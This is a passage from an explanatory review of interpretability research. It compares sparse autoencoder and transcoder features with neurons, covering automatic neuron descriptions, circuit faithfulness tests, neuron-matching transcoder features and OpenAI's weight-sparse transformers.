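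Researchers can keep the rest of the model's calculation intact during experiments by adding the error back after they change a feature, as Chanin and colleagues did in their spelling tests. This still leaves the error unexplained.

### Polysemantic and duplicate features

Most comparisons of neurons and features give every feature equal weight, even though some features are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined the most active features in more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation at a token. Even in dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for about 8% of total activation.

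To test how well a description captured a feature, a language model was given the description and three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the texts by activation. Guessing would produce the correct order about 17% of the time. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the features contributing most to a model's computation are less monosemantic. The average gap is small. It was about 5 points for TopK autoencoders and not significant for JumpReLU or one other type. The test also can't fully distinguish a feature with several meanings from a feature with one meaning that is hard to describe. However, in artificial data with known concepts, dominant features were also less likely to stay within a single concept, which makes it more plausible that some really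 do have several meanings.

In the median dictionary, the dominant features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with a similar output direction) as the average active feature. Near-duplicates can remain because the usual loss penalises activity but does not penalise two features for having similar directions if they seldom fire together.

Several features in a dictionary can have nearly the same effect on the model's output but fire in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, for example, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations, in places where neither was active, raised the score of the output token "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61).

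Sharding spreads one effect over the pages of several features, unlike a polysemantic neuron, which puts several concepts on one page. Someone who read only the example texts would probably give two of these features unrelated labels. Their lists of output tokens should be more similar, so comparing them may reveal the connection. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the most dominant features separately before using a dictionary to explain or change a model's behaviour.

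### How useful are the features?

A feature can have all these faults and still be useful, so researchers have compared dictionaries with other methods on practical tasks, especially detecting a concept and steering a model.

#### Detecting and steering

The usual alternative for detection is a linear probe. Like Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes, it learns from labelled examples, but it can use the whole activation vector. Chanin and colleagues trained probes to recognise a word's first letter and compared them with the best-matching features in Google's dictionaries. No dictionary performed as well as the probes. Very sparse dictionaries tended to have features that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while less sparse ones had the opposite problem.

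The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because researchers train it for the exact task, while the autoencoder learns its features without labels and must cover everything else in the activations too. But the comparison still matters in practice, because anyone with labelled examples can train a probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They focused on conditions where features might be expected to help, such as few examples or incorrect labels. Classifiers based on features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

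Results for steering were also poor at first. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that asking Gemma 2 for a concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed its activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive for steering or detection. Poorly chosen features may be part of the reason. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reported that leaving out features with little effect on the matching output made steering results two to three times better, and competitive with those of methods trained on labelled examples.

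Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a different use in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They compared methods for finding the part of an activation vector that holds a particular step in a model's reasoning. Dictionary features did no better than the vector's plain coordinates, and a method trained with labels did best. This is a serious result because researchers had adopted dictionary features to replace those coordinates, which seemed to be poor units.

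#### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes worked very well, even on kinds of request that were not in the training data, but classifiers based on a few sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those kinds.

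The team did not abandon the method, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. But Google had produced some of the most widely used dictionaries, so its decision carried more weight than criticism from researchers who had never relied on them.

Improved training has narrowed some of the gaps. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries isolated concepts better than the other autoencoders they tested, for example when removing gender information from a classifier meant to recognise professions. These comparisons were between autoencoders, so they don't show that Matryoshka dictionaries would beat a probe.

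#### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend dictionary features in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. Training a probe requires examples of a concept, but researchers can use a dictionary to find candidate concepts that nobody had thought to label.

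The best evidence for this defence comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They trained autoencoders on vectors representing whole texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with. It also suggested new differences between the speeches of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

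These results show that features can help people discover patterns in a collection of texts. They are weaker evidence about how a language model works, because the model may not use a feature even if it reflects a real pattern in the texts.

The other problems also affect discovery, since a dictionary trained from another seed may contain an interesting feature that the first one lacks, and a larger dictionary may split that feature into pieces. A feature can suggest an idea worth testing, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The 2026 work on stability makes the defence more practical, because researchers who train several dictionaries can check whether a discovery reappears before they spend time on experiments.

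## Why have researchers gone back to neurons?

Researchers have gone back to neurons because neurons proved more useful than the comparisons of 2023 and 2024 suggested. Language models now write better descriptions of them, and a 2026 study explained a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as dictionary features. Another study found that many dictionary features closely copy single neurons. Neurons also need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. But their weaker activations are still hard to interpret, and dictionaries find some concepts that no single neuron seems to represent.

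### Better descriptions

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, kept the basic cycle of describing and predicting that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Their main change was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best one:

1. They ran Llama on a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and collected each neuron's top-activating examples.
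2. A version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions, using a different selection of 10 to 20 examples each time.
3. A second model predicted the neuron's activations on new text from each description, and the team kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

Five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer show why this helped:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
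|---|---|
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The neuron's top examples included English, Russian and Italian texts on unrelated subjects, so it was easy to miss that the words activating it shared part of their spelling. If there had been only one attempt to describe the neuron, the page would probably have shown one of the bad descriptions.

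Choi and colleagues also trained both models for the task. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the best ones. They trained a small Llama model to predict the activation level for every token directly. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. Scoring a single explanation in the early version of Neuronpedia had cost about five times that per-neuron figure.

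A member of the team described 100 random neurons to compare human descriptions with the automatic ones. This person had written the best descriptions among four experts in a trial, and could check the score and revise. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, whereas GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons had been worse than human ones. But the automatic descriptions had an advantage, because the program chose from 25 attempts per neuron and the person from about three, and because the model that predicted the activations had been trained on automatic descriptions. When the team used a larger Llama model without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

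These scores are not comparable with the average of 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, because the models, texts and predictors all differ. They also come from 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, the kind of test that Oikarinen and colleagues later found scores some wrong descriptions too highly. Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not cover weaker activations, and that neurons which matter for a particular answer often have activations below the top range. They also found neurons labelled as being about the Bible that were active on texts with no biblical content. Better descriptions had made the neurons easier to search, but many neurons probably still had several meanings.

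### Splitting a neuron's activations

Some of a neuron's meanings are easy to separate because one produces positive activations and another produces negative ones. Llama's neurons are gated, so Transluce described their positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's most negative activations were on text about places in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive activations were on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A page with only the positive examples would have left out the Pacific Northwest.

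GLUScope separates the activations further, by the signs of the two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, in the formula Swish(*g*) × *u*. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so when *g* is negative, the activation's magnitude is at most about 0.28 times that of *u*. These cases therefore seldom appear in an ordinary list of the highest activations, even if they have the clearest meaning, as in the "again" neuron.

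GLUScope also shows how often each combination occurs, which can correct a guess based on the weights. The two sets of input weights in the "again" neuron are very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected *g* and *u* to have the same sign most of the time. But *g* was positive and *u* negative in about 68% of cases. The strongest examples of this combination usually came just before an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

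Each page is long because it lists examples for *g*, *u* and Swish(*g*), as well as the final activation, for each combination of signs. Gerstner and Schütze published pages for only a few neurons, reasoning that nobody could read a page for every neuron in a model. They also released the activation data, so others can make pages for more neurons without rerunning the model on all the text.

The sign of a neuron's activation can't separate two meanings that both produce positive activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to split such meanings. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron's top examples, then breaks them into separate conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment in code". A program groups conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o then rewrites one condition from each group in up to five rounds, using scores for how well each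 version predicts the neuron's activations.

They tested this on 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

The number of meanings is probably an overestimate. The program groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote, not the activations, so two ways of describing the same pattern can count as two meanings. One neuron's three final descriptions were the word "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea. A single description in Transluce's style was that the neuron responded to certain American cities, often near a mention of a university, which seems at least as useful. Liu and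 colleagues also chose the neurons that were active most often, which may have more meanings than a typical neuron.

NeuronScope's main test compares it only with a version of itself that skips the rewriting. Both versions split neurons into the same number of meanings, so the test doesn't show whether several descriptions are better than one. The comparison with Transluce-style descriptions consists of side-by-side examples. NeuronScope also relies on a neuron's strongest activations, so it could miss a meaning that produces only weak ones.

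### A fairer comparison

Evidence for dictionary features had also come from tests of how a model produces an answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues looked for the units a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They found that far fewer dictionary features than neurons could account for the model's behaviour, which seemed to show that the features matched the parts of the calculation much better than neurons did.

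*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* contradicted this result in 2026. Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons did about as well as dictionary features.

#### How to measure a circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's units, together with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a particular task. In one such task, the model reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is" as the next word. Researchers measure this preference, *m*, as the score the model gives "are" minus the score it gives "is".

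To test a circuit, they fix every unit outside it at its average activation and let the units inside it work normally. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with no units working) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with no units working)

Suppose *m* is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 when every unit is fixed at its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit is active. The faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.94, where a perfect circuit scores 1.

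A circuit could score well even if the rest of the model could do the same job without it. Researchers therefore also do the reverse, holding the circuit's units fixed and letting all the others run normally. If *m* is then 0.7, the same formula gives 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.06. This second measure is called completeness, and it should be close to 0. Researchers aim for good values on both measures with as few units as possible.

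#### Which neurons?

Earlier studies had compared dictionary features with the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are not neurons in the sense used here. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block outputs 4,096 numbers, and each mixes contributions from all 14,336 of the block's neurons. Unlike a neuron, an output number has no nonlinear function of its own that would make it more likely to align with a concept.

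When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead of the block's output, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, and dictionary features lost most of their advantage. The comparison that had seemed to count against neurons was therefore largely a comparison with the block's output.

#### Choosing the units

The remaining gap came from the method for choosing which units to include. It would take too long to test every possible circuit, so researchers estimate each unit's importance from two versions of a sentence, such as "The parents" and "The parent":

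importance = (activation on the first − activation on the second) × gradient

Here the gradient is how much *m* changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its estimated importance is 0.4.

The estimate can be wrong because the gradient may change between the two activations. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points in between. This takes several passes through the model and can still be noisy. Arora and colleagues used a newer method, RelP, which simplifies the model for one input. For example, Swish(*g*) multiplies *g* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *g*. RelP fixes this factor at its value for that input, so the output changes in proportion to *g*. It treats attention in a similar way and needs only one backward pass. The researchers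 used the simplified model only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as few as with dictionary features. RelP slightly helped features from the MLP block's output but not those from the residual stream. The neurons also performed well when the researchers chose them without the second version of each sentence, which is useful because ordinary text does not come in matched pairs.

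The test covers only four kinds of short sentence and one point of grammar, so dictionary features might still do better on other tasks. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Reaching a faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections, far too many for a person to read.

#### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model seems to need to first identify the state as Texas. Anthropic researchers had found evidence of this step in another model in 2025, using features from cross-layer transcoders.

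The method selected 257 neurons in Llama. The researchers then read Transluce's descriptions, picked 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that the Anthropic researchers had found with dictionary features.

To check the labels, they multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

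The labels fit the groups better than they fit some of the individual neurons. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". Someone browsing these neurons' pages would have little reason to connect them with Dallas or Austin. In the test, the groups affected the answer as expected, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, and the other 234 might complicate the explanation.

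Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They think researchers need better descriptions and a more principled way to group neurons. Above all, they recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with the neurons' activations, because it is unclear how much dictionaries improve on them.

### Dictionary features that copy neurons

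Mengyu Ye and colleagues had already tried a fairer comparison in 2025, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They ignored neurons' weaker activations and treated the rest like dictionary-feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

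Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest one reason for such results. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the features were close copies of neurons.

To compare a feature with a gated neuron, they needed a single input direction for the neuron, which has two sets of input weights. When *g* is large and positive, Swish(*g*) is almost equal to *g*, so the activation is about *g* × *u*. This can be rewritten as

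*g* × *u* = ¼(*u* + *g*)² − ¼(*u* − *g*)²

A strongly positive activation therefore needs a large value of *u* + *g*, and a strongly negative one needs *u* − *g* to be far from zero. The neuron behaves like two units, each with its own input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input weights and output direction were both similar to those of one of these units. They required a similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder, where 1 means the same direction.

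Neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of the transcoders' activations two thirds of the way through each model, and for more than half in most transcoders. Their share of the dictionaries was much smaller, because they fire more often than other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 9% of the features but 64% of the activations. They were rare in early layers, where neurons may be more polysemantic.

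A neuron feature is an inexact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, and only in some of the same contexts. The feature's page could therefore be easier to read than the neuron's, even though both represent much the same thing.

#### Which features reappear?

Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder again from different random weights. They trained pairs of transcoders of five sizes on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B:

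| Features in each dictionary | Features found in both | Share of these that were neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

A dictionary about 32 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many stable features. The largest dictionary, with a million features, had 22,000 stable ones, hardly more than the 20,480 units that the layer's 10,240 neurons provide if positive and negative activations count separately. But more than half of those stable features did not match a neuron.

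The results also depend on how researchers train the transcoder. In the TopK transcoders, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting weights, which helps explain why they differed between runs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved a lot, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say that many stable features in such dictionaries are not neuron features. When they initialized a transcoder's input weights to the neurons' directions, the share of features with at least a loose similarity to a neuron (above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. A high share of neuron features can therefore partly reflect the choice of starting weights.

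#### Do they follow the model's calculation?

Stability doesn't prove that a feature is part of the model's calculation, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how small changes in the input affected the outputs of the original block and the transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the other features.

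A test on addition gave a similar result. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other features that affected the same part of the output had no strong effect on accuracy. In these cases, the transcoder features seem to duplicate useful neurons without adding much.

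### What dictionaries still add

Dictionary features remain better for some purposes, especially finding specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 (a perfect detector scores 1). But when the researchers looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most, dictionary features were active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and neurons in almost none.

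Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2023 with neurons that seemed to detect particular phrases. Dictionary features are still much more useful than neurons for readers who want to look up "social security".

Newer designs may reduce this advantage. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many smaller blocks, and only a few process each token. One such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Its best neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. This is far below 75.6%, but it suggests that when a model has more neurons, more of them can have specific meanings.

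Neurons also look worse when a test includes their weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a language model can tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons and features scored about the same when the test used only the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' when it used examples from the whole range. This may partly explain why features did better in Paulo and colleagues' tests, which used examples from ten levels of activation. The 2026 results therefore support a limited claim, that neurons' strongest activations are often as easy to interpret as those of dictionary features.

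Dictionaries can sometimes separate the meanings that a neuron mixes. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", one layer used three polysemantic neurons and had no neuron for red alone. Transcoders combined two to four neurons into clear features for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence, but superposition predicts such cases, and researchers built dictionaries to solve them.

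Results on imitating the whole MLP block are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons at each token and trained a correction for the block's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the block's output less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behaviour. However, the comparison of predictions gives the neurons an advantage, because the correction's training directly rewarded matching the original model's predictions and the standard transcoder loss does not.

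Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the extra concepts that transcoders find, such as phrases and "red". Their study also relied on automated measures of interpretability and included no systematic tests with people.

### Training models with readable neurons

OpenAI has tried to make neurons easier to understand by changing the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models, like the one in Neuronpedia's browser, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections makes a model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

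The resulting circuit can be simple. The complete circuit that one model uses to close a quotation in Python code has 12 units and nine connections. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, while another has a positive activation on double marks and a negative one on single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

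Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuits could still do the tasks when the researchers fixed the rest of the model at its average activation, and removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance. This is better evidence than Anthropic's readability tests provided for its SoLU models.

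Gao and colleagues also used a circuit for closing lists to predict correctly when the model would fail. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would weaken this signal, and the model did start to close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so what the researchers learned from the sparse model applied to them as well.

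These examples may be clearer than most. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

The main drawback is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

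Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with links that translated each model's activations into the other's. When they changed a unit in the sparse model for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.
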